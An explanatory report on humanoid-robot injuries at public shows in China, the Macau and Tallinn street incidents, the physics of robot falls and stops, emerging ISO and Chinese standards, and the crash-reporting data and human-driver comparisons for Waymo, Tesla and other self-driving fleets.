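Humanoid robots have hurt people in public several times since late 2025, mostly at shows in China. When a cause has been given, it was usually an operator's misjudgement or a programmed routine that continued regardless of who was nearby. These incidents are good evidence that two-legged machines can be physically dangerous, but they provide little evidence of how well autonomous humanoids perceive a street. Wheeled delivery robots have been used on streets much more, and one crossed in front of a bus in Tallinn, Estonia, on 26 October 2026.

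### Who or what was in control

| Incident | Harm | Control | Basis for the account of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiangyang, November 2025 | Girl of five lost four teeth | Human operator, in rehearsal | Museum's statement |
| Chengdu, February 2026 | Elderly spectator knocked down | Preset path, which the robot left | Press report |
| Macau, March 2026 | Woman of 70 taken to hospital, no contact | Remote operator, perhaps with some programmed behaviour | Police and owner |
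| Linyi, March 2026 | Boy struck by a robot's leg | Martial-arts routine | Rental company's statement |
| Urumqi, June 2026 | Boy kicked in the stomach | Unknown, probably a fixed routine | Video and press reports |
| Show in China, date unclear | Man's nose bloodied | Probably automatic fall recovery | Video alone |
| Saratov, Russia, reported September 2026 | None reported | Unknown | Video alone |

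The Macau incident is the only one in the table that happened on an ordinary street. The woman was looking at her phone when she noticed a robot behind her, and CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* reports that police found no physical contact. She felt unwell, went to hospital and was later discharged. Arora's (2026) *Humanoid robot “arrested” after frightening elderly woman in Macau* reports that, according to police, a man in his fifties was operating the robot remotely as a test. In The Indian Express' *‘Tech needs manners’*, the head of the education centre that owned the robot said it was controlled by a mixture of programmed instructions and remote supervision, and that it had waited behind the woman because she had stopped on a narrow pavement.

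Both accounts could be true if the man chose the route and the software handled walking and stopping. In that case the robot probably detected the woman correctly, since it didn't touch her. But it waited close behind her in the dark, when a considerate person would have stood back or spoken. A planner that treats pedestrians only as obstacles to avoid wouldn't make the robot do either.

The worst injury in the table happened at a science museum in Xiangyang, central China, where a remotely controlled robot kicked a girl in the face during a kindergarten visit. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made an error with the controls, according to *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应* (2026) in China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊). The operator was still in training, and there was no barrier. Staff were rehearsing a show that had not yet opened, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026). The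 museum opened the show a month later.

In Linyi, in eastern China, the organisers had taken more care. Four humanoids were performing on a stage behind a safety line, and staff repeatedly warned people to stay back. A boy crossed the line, and a robot's leg hit him during a martial-arts sequence. The rental company said the robot could not promptly interrupt its routine once it had received the command, 胡 (2026) reported for the business outlet Yicai in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*.

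Something similar probably happened in June, when a Unitree G1 in a clown wig spun round and kicked a boy in the stomach in Xinjiang, in north-western China. China Newsweek places what appears to be the same event at an amusement park in Urumqi's botanical garden and reports that many children were standing close to the robot with no barrier between them. The boy was not seriously hurt, according to a Shanghai Daily report cited in NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. A subheading in Prada (2026), *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, attributes to engineers the claim that the robot was functioning "as intended", but the article quotes no engineer. The claim could still be right, because the robot may have been correctly playing a recorded kick without using its sensors to check for spectators.

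The nose injury is more relevant to autonomous behaviour. A G1 lost its balance in front of a crowd, a man who appeared to be its operator tried to catch it, and its thrashing limbs hit him in the face. Futurism's *Video Shows Man Bleeding After Flailing Robot Kicks Him in Nose* reports that Eren Chen, who says he works for another robotics company, blamed software that trains the robot to do whatever it takes to stand up. Chen may have a commercial motive, and he was judging from the same video as everyone else. But his explanation is plausible, because other G1s have often thrashed in a similar way when falling.

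Developers often use reinforcement learning to train movements such as standing up. The software tries movements in simulation and receives a score for each result. If the score rewards standing up quickly and the simulation contains no people, the training does not discourage the robot from sweeping a leg through space where someone might be. If the robot then hit someone, the cause would be a gap in its training rather than a mistake about who was nearby.

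NDTV also describes a robot that tripped at a school sports day in Xinjiang in May and kept kicking. NDTV attributes the fall to confusion caused by the number of people, but offers no evidence. The kicks may have been attempts to get up, or the robot may have been running the rest of its routine on the ground.

These explanations are hard to settle because officials rarely investigate robot accidents. After a road crash in China, the traffic police issue a finding on responsibility. A lawyer told 胡 that robot cases often have no comparable third party and that victims have to go to court.

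### Balance and the stop button

A standing person or two-legged robot is always slightly falling. As a simple model, treat the robot as a stiff pole that pivots at its feet, with all its mass concentrated at height h. If it starts at rest with a small lean θ₀ and its controller does nothing, the lean after t seconds is approximately

θ(t) = θ₀ cosh(t√(g/h))

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and cosh is a function that soon grows exponentially. The G1 is 1.32 m tall and weighs about 35 kg, according to Chee (2026), in *Robot In Macau Gets “Arrested” For Harassing Pedestrian*. If its centre of mass is halfway up, at 0.66 m, a lean of 1° grows to about 3.5° in half a second and to more than 20° in one second.

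To prevent this, the controller measures the robot's tilt and joint positions, calculates a correction and sends commands to the motors, many times a second. It can press harder with the toes or heels, swing the arms, or take a step. When a shove gives the centre of mass a speed v, the robot can stop itself by placing a foot about

d = v√(h/g)

beyond its centre of mass, in the direction of the push. For a G1 pushed to 0.5 m/s, that is roughly 13 cm.

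In the Saratov video, a customer shoved a shop robot, which then moved towards him while kicking and swinging its arms. Kiến Thức's *Robot Nga gây tranh cãi khi lao về phía khách hàng* suggests that the robot may have been automatically trying to regain its balance. That could explain the stagger, but the first recovery step should take a robot away from the person who pushed it. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes the robot taking up a fighting stance seconds later, which looks more like a stored routine or an operator's command. A fault in the balance software is also possible. Adevărul's *Roboții umanoizi încep să creeze probleme* points out that the video does not show that the robot chose to retaliate.

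The usual emergency stop on an industrial machine cuts power to its motors. A robot arm bolted to the floor can then hold its position with brakes, and a small delivery robot stays upright on its wheels, but a biped is likely to fall. It folds up if its joints go limp and topples like a pole if brakes lock them.

Leaving the motors on is also dangerous, because faulty software can keep moving the arms and legs. One compromise is a controlled collapse, in which the robot crouches or kneels before the power goes off. Qualcomm said its prototype "performed its designed 'safe-collapse' sequence" and lowered itself to its knees after a communication fault during a keynote at the 2026 Computex trade fair in Taipei. But Asianet Newsable's *AI Humanoid Robot Crashes Face-First Onstage During Live Demo At Computex 2026* describes it landing on its face with a loud thud. It may have done both. A collapse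 that ends with the robot face down can still endanger anyone standing in front of it.

A controlled collapse also takes time and needs working sensors, motors and control software. Halfway through a high kick, a robot is standing on one foot and must lower the other before it can crouch. This may be why the robot in Linyi could not stop partway through its routine. Developers could require a safe exit from every pose in a routine and leave out any movement without one.

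The stop command also has to reach the robot. In a Chinese demonstration reported in September 2026, a robot kicked its developer and knocked the remote control out of his hand, according to Adevărul. He dodged a second kick and wasn't hurt. If that remote held the only stop button, he had no way to stop the robot before it kicked again.

### The energy of a fall

The energy released when a robot falls is approximately

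E = mgh

where m is its mass and h is the height through which its centre of mass drops. For a G1 with its centre of mass at 0.66 m, that is 35 × 9.81 × 0.66, or about 227 joules (J). A 7 kg bowling ball dropped from 3.3 m has the same energy. The true figure is somewhat lower, because the centre of mass stops a little above the ground. If the robot topples stiffly, like a uniform pole, the top of its head lands at about 6 m/s, or 14 mph.

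Safety limits for robots that work beside people are far lower. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for such robots, based its limits on the onset of pain. Its 2016 edition allowed a force of up to about 280 N in a brief blow to the chest, and modelled the chest as a spring with a stiffness k of 25,000 N/m. The energy needed to compress that spring until it pushes back with force F is

E = F²/(2k) = 280²/50,000 ≈ 1.6 J

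The fall therefore releases about 140 times as much energy as the chest limit allows. The damage wouldn't necessarily be 140 times as great, because much of the energy would go into the floor and the robot's own structure, and a blow above the pain limit may cause only a bruise. But if even 1% of the energy went into someone's chest, the blow would exceed the limit. A small child on the ground beside the robot could receive far more than 1%, possibly to the head.

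Most of the reported injuries came from kicks. A foot and shin with an effective mass of 2 kg, swinging at 4 m/s, carry 16 J, ten times the chest limit of 1.6 J. The mass and speed are guesses, but no realistic values for a martial-arts kick would bring the energy below that limit. Organisers should assume that any such kick can injure a spectator, and they should keep people out of reach.

### Crowds, delay and untested software

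How far away should people stand? A manager at one amusement park told 中国新闻周刊 that nobody in the industry knows, though a rough answer follows from the same reasoning as a car's stopping distance. If a person approaches at speed v, the robot or its operator takes t₁ seconds to notice, and the robot needs t₂ seconds to finish its movement safely, the distance should be at least

D = r + v(t₁ + t₂)

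where r is the robot's reach. Suppose a child runs forward at 2 m/s and the robot's leg reaches 0.7 m. If the software notices in 0.3 s and needs another 0.7 s to put its foot down, the distance is 2.7 m. If the robot is playing a fixed routine and an operator needs 1.5 s to notice and press a button, it rises to 5.1 m. That is further than most organisers could keep a crowd with a line on the floor, so a show with kicks needs a solid barrier.

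Crowds make falls more likely and more dangerous. A G1 that topples sideways covers a strip of ground about half a metre wide and 1.3 m long. On a quiet pavement with one person per 10 m², that strip contains 0.07 people on average, so the robot would usually hit nobody. In an audience with two people per square metre, it contains 1.3 people on average. The crowd also occupies ground where the robot might have stepped to regain its balance, and spectators who reach out to touch it can push it over.

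Zhou Di, an engineer on a government expert panel, told 胡 that in crowded places children run unpredictably and spectators standing close easily block a robot's sensors, so organisers cannot rely on the robot to recognise danger. Zhou added that many shows do not reduce the robots' force and range of movement, because smaller movements look less impressive. Reducing both is probably the cheapest precaution, and unlike obstacle avoidance, it works even when the robot has not detected anyone.

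The software in a show may also differ from what the manufacturer tested. China Newsweek reports that science museums often buy Unitree robots and have them further developed for performances. A new dance can include a turn or kick that brings the robot closer to the audience. This may have happened in an undated case described by Infobae, in which a G1 swung round during a dance and hit a child in the face with its outstretched arm. A former rental worker told 胡 that a fast learner can operate a common model after an hour or two, and that operators need no licence.

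Unitree launched the H2-X for security patrols and rescue work on 21 October 2026. The next day, during the company's demonstration at a conference in Hangzhou, the robot fell after a sideways jump and the lower part of its right leg came off, according to Lebanon24's *روبوت يستعرض مهاراته القتالية… فتُخلع ساقه أمام الجمهور!*. The jump is a poor test of a patrol robot, which should rarely need to jump like that, but a robot that can lose a leg when it lands badly needs thorough testing before it works near the public.

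### Traffic duty in Hangzhou and Shanghai

Some humanoid robots already do regular work on public streets. On 1 May 2026, traffic police in Hangzhou, eastern China, stationed 15 of them near West Lake, a popular tourist area. Phonandroid's *Ces robots humanoïdes règlent la circulation en Chine* reports that they direct pedestrians and two-wheelers, help people find their way, and use cameras to detect people riding without helmets or stepping into the road. If someone ignores three warnings, the robot sends images to the police, and a human officer decides what to do.

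Shanghai began a smaller pilot in July, with two humanoids at junctions near an exhibition hall. The city's police say the robots use their cameras to recognise traffic lights, direct traffic accordingly and return to a booth to charge, according to 上海发布's *新型交管机器人亮相申城，试点赋能道路交通管理* (2026). Neither account specifies whether the robots walk on legs or roll on wheels, which greatly affects what happens if they lose power.

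A stationary traffic robot can cause an accident. If it mistakes a red light for green and waves pedestrians across, they may step in front of a car. A data link to the signal controller would avoid this error. The Hangzhou robots coordinate their gestures with the traffic lights, but it is unclear whether they detect the lights' state by cable, radio or camera. No independent study has measured how accurately these robots detect violations, and the claims about Shanghai's trial come from the police who run it.

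### The red light in Tallinn

The record of street deliveries by robot is longer and comes mainly from small wheeled machines. At about 6 p.m. on 26 October 2026, in the dark, one of them entered a pedestrian crossing in central Tallinn on a red light and was hit by a bus, according to the city's transport company, which cited the bus driver and other road users. The driver braked hard, standing passengers fell, and the bus pushed the robot along the road. The company said up to nine people were injured, according to ERR News' *Passengers injured after collision between bus and delivery robot in Tallinn*.

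The injuries were probably not severe. The driver asked whether anyone needed an ambulance, and nobody said yes, so the bus continued its route. One passenger later complained of a health problem, according to ERR News' *Starship plans software changes to improve delivery robots' safety*.

The robot, developed by Starship Technologies, was making a delivery for Bolt. Starship's head of operations, Pepe Aaviksoo, said darkness and a lit billboard behind the traffic lights may have confused the system. The pedestrian and vehicle signals also lined up from the robot's position. He added that the robot's light sensor had not worked properly and that it may have crossed partly because no vehicles were approaching, according to El Cronista's *Delivery robot ran a red light, crashed and fled the scene*.

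On this account, the robot's first mistake was a perception error. Lights meant for another lane may also have misled Tesla's software. The explanation about approaching vehicles is harder to accept, because a bus was approaching. The robot must have failed to detect it, failed to check far enough down the road, or misjudged how long the bus would take to arrive. A slow robot has to detect traffic from far away because, at 1.5 m/s, it needs nearly 7 seconds to cross 10 m, and a bus at 50 km/h covers about 93 m in that time.

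Checking for traffic should have been a safeguard against a misread light, but if darkness impaired both checks, they were likely to fail together. The robot could have asked a human for help when the signal was hard to read. The software would have had to detect that its reading was unreliable, because Starship's staff don't watch each robot continuously, which Aaviksoo said was impossible with several thousand robots around the world.

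Early reports said the robot had fled. Aaviksoo disputed this, saying it had contacted the company's support team, whose job was to move it off the road, and then waited by the kerb for about ten minutes. Moving it out of traffic was reasonable, and much less dangerous than the Cruise robotaxi's manoeuvre with a woman underneath it. Aaviksoo also said the situation had seemed clear because the bus had left and there were no emergency vehicles. The injured people were on the bus, where the robot's cameras probably could not show them. A robot's support team should call the other driver's company before concluding that nobody is hurt.

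Before the crash, Starship's robots had made 11 million deliveries, travelled 24 million km and successfully crossed this junction more than 4,000 times, according to dpa's *Lieferroboter baut Unfall mit Bus und fährt weiter* (2026). By the statistical rule used earlier for Waymo's dark signals, 4,000 crossings without a failure are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about one in 1,300. Many of those crossings may also have been in daylight, when the billboard would have mattered less. Starship has not published how many were after dark, which is the relevant number.

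The company changed its route to avoid the junction during its investigation and plans to improve the software, according to *Робот Starship попал в аварию и «сбежал» с места ДТП* (2026).

The 24 million km travelled by Starship's robots do not give a reliable injury rate either. Estonia's Transport Administration had no earlier delivery-robot crash with casualties in its database, but its head of road safety said some may have gone unreported. *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a 73-year-old woman in Arizona is suing Starship and alleges that a robot knocked her down and rammed her as she tried to get up. Starship can state how far its robots have travelled, but no humanoid maker has published a comparable figure for public streets.

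No robot hit the Tallinn passengers or the woman in Macau, so limits on force and energy would not have protected them. A humanoid that walks into a road on a red light could make a bus brake just as hard. If it fell there, it would be a larger obstacle and might not get up.

### International standards

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has long had safety standards for robots, but they do not fully cover machines that balance. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, such as welding arms, and their installation, but not the risks of moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes robots that balance actively. ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry. BSI, the British standards body, used these gaps to justify a new standard.

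The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled machines. The standard's main addition is to treat loss of balance as a separate hazard, which was unnecessary in standards for fixed arms. A planned second part will cover how companies install and use such robots.

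| Standard | What it covers | Humanoids among the public? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots and their installation | No |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | No |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots outside industry | Possibly, depending on use |
| ISO 25785-1 (draft) | Balancing robots in industry | No |

The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. It would not cover most of the incidents above because they happened in public, and in some a person was also steering. In June 2026 it was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text. humanoidliability.pages.dev's *iso 25785 humanoid safety standards* estimates publication in 2027.

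For public places, ISO refers to other standards such as ISO 13482. That standard may cover a humanoid working in a shop or hospital, but it applies to service robots in general and lacks detailed requirements on falling. The industrial draft could still help, because a manufacturer that develops a safe way to stop a biped in a factory can use the same method on a pavement. However, the manufacturer cannot assume that pedestrians will have the training and helmets that factory workers can be given.

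### Chinese standards and city rules

China has moved faster, publishing six national standards for humanoids in October 2026 that take effect on 1 April 2027. They advise a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people, about half an adult's strolling pace, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). They also require the robot to update its measurements of its own body at least 200 times a second and to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds. At that update rate, the controller can react before a small lean has grown by more than about 8%, whereas the language models tested on robots took seconds to respond.

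The speed limit would reduce the harm when a robot walks into someone. A 35 kg robot moving at 0.5 m/s has about 4.4 J of kinetic energy, a fiftieth of what it releases when it falls. But a fall releases the same energy at any walking speed, so slowing down protects bystanders from falls only if it makes them rarer. The six standards are recommended, not mandatory, according to RFID世界网's *首批六项人形机器人国标发布* (2026), so the newspaper overstates the limit's force when it calls 0.5 m/s a safety "red line".

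Mandatory rules are further away. 72news.ru's *Китай решил запретить роботам вызывать у людей эмоциональную зависимость* (2026) reports that China's industry ministry proposed nine compulsory standards for humanoids in December 2026, with 18 months to draft each and public comment from 3 to 9 December. If drafting takes the full 18 months, the standards will be ready in mid-2028 at the earliest. Press coverage has concentrated on the ethics standard, which would discourage emotional dependence on robots. According to Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard*, it would also require each robot to have a tamper-proof identifier. This could help investigators trace a machine seen in a video.

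A separate plan from the same ministry calls for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, covering safety among many other subjects, according to 周 (2026), in *国家人形机器人产业标准体系建设指南将公开征求意见*. Whether any of them specifies how a biped must stop near people matters more than how many there are. Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* reports that guidelines from China's science ministry require that humans always be able to pause or terminate a robot's actions. For humanoids, that principle should also include a requirement to stop without falling on anyone.

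Cities are working on where robots may go. *机器人进街巷 城市空间怎么改 上海首次发布城市空间营造实践成果* (戚, 2026) describes a scheme that Shanghai presented in December 2026, with four levels of access, L1 to L4, based on how closely a robot contacts people and shares their space. These levels are unrelated to SAE International's levels for cars. The document also recommends gentle ramps, wide turning areas and paving that is neither slippery nor reflective. Level ground should reduce falls, and less glare should help cameras, but a city can adapt only some of its streets.

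To prevent accidents at shows, a development zone in Beijing is testing a requirement that organisers of commercial robot performances have approval, safety staff and an electronic fence that keeps the robots within the performance area, according to 胡. The fence would stop robots from straying into the audience, as happened in Chengdu, but organisers would also need a physical barrier to stop spectators from climbing over the line, as a boy did in Linyi.

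### No injury rate for humanoids

Nobody can calculate an injury rate for humanoid robots in public, because there are no figures for the number of injuries or the amount of exposure, such as hours spent near people. Global Times reports that China made more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, but a production count does not measure how many are in warehouses, laboratories or shopping centres.

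The injury rate is very uncertain. Suppose the press reports ten injuries in a year. If 2,000 robots each spend an hour a day near the public, that is one reported injury per 73,000 hours. With 20,000 robots, it is one per 730,000 hours. If the press hears of only one injury in ten, both actual rates are ten times higher.

The Hangzhou traffic robots could provide a cleaner sample, because their number and working hours are roughly known. If all 15 had worked 8.5 hours a day from 1 May to 5 December, they would have accumulated about 28,000 hours. Even if they injured nobody in that time, the true rate could still be as high as one injury per 9,300 hours, or about one per robot every three years.

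Chinese insurers have begun to sell liability cover for robots, but they have almost no claims history from which to set premiums, a lawyer told 胡. Models also change quickly, and manufacturers may not want to share their data. Experts quoted by China Newsweek want mandatory reporting of robot accidents in public places, similar to what the United States already requires for certain car crashes.

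Such reports would need to record who or what was controlling the robot. An hour of remote-controlled dancing behind a barrier provides almost no evidence about the safety of autonomous walking on a busy pavement, and if the two were counted together, a low injury rate for the first could hide a high one for the second.

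## Crash reports and comparisons with human drivers

Crashes are much better documented for self-driving cars than for humanoid robots. NHTSA has required companies to report certain self-driving car crashes since 2021, and Waymo also publishes its mileage. Waymo's own analysis and an independent one both find that its driverless cars crash much less often per mile than human drivers do. Most of its competitors don't publish enough data to calculate a comparable rate.

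### What the Standing General Order requires

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and applies to a list of named companies. They must report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. This includes crashes in which the car touched nothing but contributed to another vehicle's crash, for example by braking.

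| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | Report | Report | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report | No report | 5 days |
| Damage above $1,000 | Report | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Damage of $1,000 or less | Report only if the car crashed alone or struck something | No report | 15th of the next month |

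Earlier versions had no $1,000 threshold, so counts from before and after June 2025 are not directly comparable.

The order covers only crashes, so a Waymo car that passes a stopped school bus, enters a closed freeway lane or blocks a fire engine doesn't appear in the data unless a collision follows. Companies also don't have to report how many cars they operate or how far those cars drive. They can claim confidentiality for the software version, the written account of the crash, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain.

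### Why raw counts cannot rank companies

Waymo's cars were involved in 797 reported crashes in six months, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). They drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 100 million in six months, which works out at roughly 8 crashes per million miles. Tesla's driverless robotaxis had 24 crashes between May and September 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* by Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of the company. They had covered nearly 2 million miles in all by the end of September, which works out at roughly 12 crashes per million miles.

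Even these rates are a poor way to rank the two fleets. Tesla's rate is based on only 24 crashes, so random variation alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 18. The two fleets also drive on different streets. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically may report more crashes than one that relies on owners to report them.

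The files need a lot of cleaning too. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, reduced 3,773 filings to 2,668 distinct incidents. Companies also fill in the same field differently. For a car with no driver, Waymo enters "None" as the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Searching the 2021–2024 records for "None" therefore returns 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. Tow-aways can overstate the damage, because a company may tow a lightly damaged car that can't resume driving itself. Only the self-driving car was towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was.

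Crash counts can still point to a defect, which is why NHTSA collects them. In May 2026 the agency announced an investigation into Avride, which supplies robotaxis to Uber in Dallas. Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety* reports 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin since the beginning of December, one of which allegedly caused a minor injury. Videos show Avride's cars moving into neighbouring lanes or cars, failing to slow for vehicles ahead and hitting stationary objects. NHTSA wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence".

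Avride's crash rate can't be calculated from 16 crashes without its mileage, but similar mistakes on video are a good reason to examine the software. A safety driver was monitoring the system in every crash, and safety drivers presumably prevented others, so the count probably understates how often the software went wrong.

### California's disengagement reports

Since 2014, California has required companies testing self-driving cars in the state to report each year how often a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or another concern. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

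The DMV says disengagement reports are not designed for comparing companies, but people often use miles per disengagement to do so. Suppose two companies each have software that makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they are in doubt, and they take over nine times unnecessarily for every real mistake, so it reports one disengagement per 1,000 miles. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure, and it reports one per 10,000 miles. The second company appears ten times better, but its testing is probably more dangerous because its drivers wait longer to take over.

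A company can also improve its score by testing on easy roads. The reports exclude cars operating under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service, so they omit most of Waymo's driving in the state.

The DMV has proposed replacing disengagements with other measures, including mileage, traffic violations, stalled driverless cars and hard braking during tests. A braking event would count if the car slowed by at least 3 m/s, at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 mph or more. Hard braking is easier to define than a driver's doubts, but a car may brake hard for a real child or for an object that isn't there, and a car that never detects the child doesn't brake at all. The 35 mph minimum also excludes most streets outside schools.

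### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo's latest peer-reviewed comparison, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million driverless miles and 11 types of crash. Waymo reports 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. The company has since applied the same methods to 271.3 million miles driven in five metropolitan areas through June 2026.

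Waymo calculates the human rate from police-reported crashes and traffic mileage in the same counties. It counts only passenger vehicles and excludes freeways. Because crashes are more common in dense districts, it gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68, which raises it by 47%.

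The comparison also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A collision between a Waymo car and a human driver adds one vehicle to Waymo's total. Comparing the number of crashed Waymo vehicles with the number of human crashes would make Waymo look nearly twice as bad as it is.

| Crashes with any reported injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
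|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front-to-rear | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | −82% |

Across all crash types, Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the human benchmark of 3.77. Based on about 182 Waymo crashes, the 95% interval for this reduction is roughly 79% to 85%, assuming the benchmark is exact. If the benchmark were not corrected for unreported injuries, the reduction would still be about 74%.

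The reduction in serious-injury crashes is larger but less precise. Waymo's figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or worse, compared with about 58 for human drivers, which is 95% fewer (interval about 85% to 99%). Waymo uses police reports to confirm these cases and marks a crash "unknown" if it can't obtain the report in time. Three more cases would cut the reduction to 90%.

### The independent study and the choice of benchmark

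The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, tested Waymo's record with a different method. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the written account of every crash from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They discarded trivial contacts, which made up 78% of the sample. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million, which was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06 (95% interval: 60% to 75%).

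The reduction varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, Waymo's rate was slightly higher than the human rate, but Collision Repair Mag notes that this is based on about 555,000 miles. At Waymo's rate there, that distance works out to two crashes. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin and reported 84% fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

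San Francisco is harder to explain because Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. Most of the disagreement comes from the estimates of human drivers' crash rates. Waymo's benchmark for the city is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. The correction for unreported injuries accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in that difference. Much of the rest probably reflects geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo's is weighted towards the crowded streets where its cars drive.

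Waymo is right that suburban driving is a poor standard for a car in the city centre. But the exact percentage depends heavily on this adjustment, and Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the traffic data are annual averages. The direction of the result is much more certain. Even Waymo's broadly defined injury rate in San Francisco, 0.67, is 47% lower than the low IIHS figure of 1.27.

The same kinds of crashes also remain in both studies. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often, though the second figure is uncertain enough that there may be no difference. If robotaxis cause rear-end crashes by braking unpredictably, as some people suspect, they haven't caused enough to push the rate above that of human drivers.

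### Empty cars, new cars and careful drivers

In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang measured how empty cars affected injury rates across all operators, using only the more severe crashes. Someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes involving an occupied driverless car, 14% of those involving an empty one and 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in injury rates between driverless and human-driven cars.

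If all of Waymo's cars had carried people, their injury crashes might have risen by the same proportion as in Jang's data, from 182 to about 284, which would still be 72% below the benchmark. Waymo answers this objection by citing airbag deployments, which don't depend on whether anyone is on board and are also 82% lower.

Infobae reports that other critics say a comparison with the average human-driven car, which may be old, mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo cites research with the reinsurer Swiss Re on insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the human-driven cars therefore seems to explain little of the difference.

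The average driver is also a low standard, because human crash rates include people who are drunk, distracted or aggressive. Teoh and colleagues stress that beating those rates doesn't make a driverless car "safe". Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is unknown. Waymo's injury rate would be 64% lower than theirs if they crashed half as often as the average driver, and 29% lower if they crashed a quarter as often.

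A smaller and less discussed gap in the method is that Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched its car, to match police data. If a Waymo car stops suddenly and two vehicles behind it collide without hitting it, the federal order requires a report, but Waymo's published rate doesn't include the crash.

IIHS president David Harkey accepts that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale", but in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) he argues that the federal data are too weak to monitor a large expansion. His researchers had to read hundreds of crash accounts by hand, nearly all of them partly redacted. Software can't easily take over this work. When Jang had a language model code the accounts, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle, apparently because it followed the operator's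 version of events.

### Tesla's figures

Tesla says that FSD has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to Motorhead. That figure measures the software and a supervising driver together, so it can't show how often FSD would crash alone. Tesla's safety reports have also traditionally counted a crash only if the system was active within five seconds of impact, whereas the federal order uses 30 seconds.

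The mix of roads also affects the comparison. Only 42% of the FSD miles in Tesla's October 2026 report were off the highway. If city streets have three times the crash rate of highways, a driver with 70% city miles would crash about 30% more often than an equally good driver with 42%. This difference is far too small to explain a ninefold gap, but it is one of several that favour Tesla.

Motorhead counted 950 Tesla crashes with airbag deployments in the federal driver-assistance data for January to September 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. It says crashes grew faster than miles driven. If so, FSD's record is getting worse, perhaps because more of its driving is now in cities. That would not establish the claim in Motorhead's headline that FSD is less safe than human drivers.

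In five of Tesla's robotaxi crash reports, a remote human was steering the car when it crashed, yet Tesla reported its automated system as engaged. In two of these, only the written account mentioned the remote driver. A reader who relied on the coded fields would blame the software for a person's mistake and miss that the software had needed a person to drive.

In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three fatal US crashes in federal records and questioned how much the public can learn from redacted files. The software version and the account of the crash are both blacked out, so nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA can tell which system was on or what it did.

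### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are so rare that even a huge mileage says little about them. Suppose fatal crashes happen at random at a rate of p per mile. The probability of none in n miles is

P(none) = e^(−pn)

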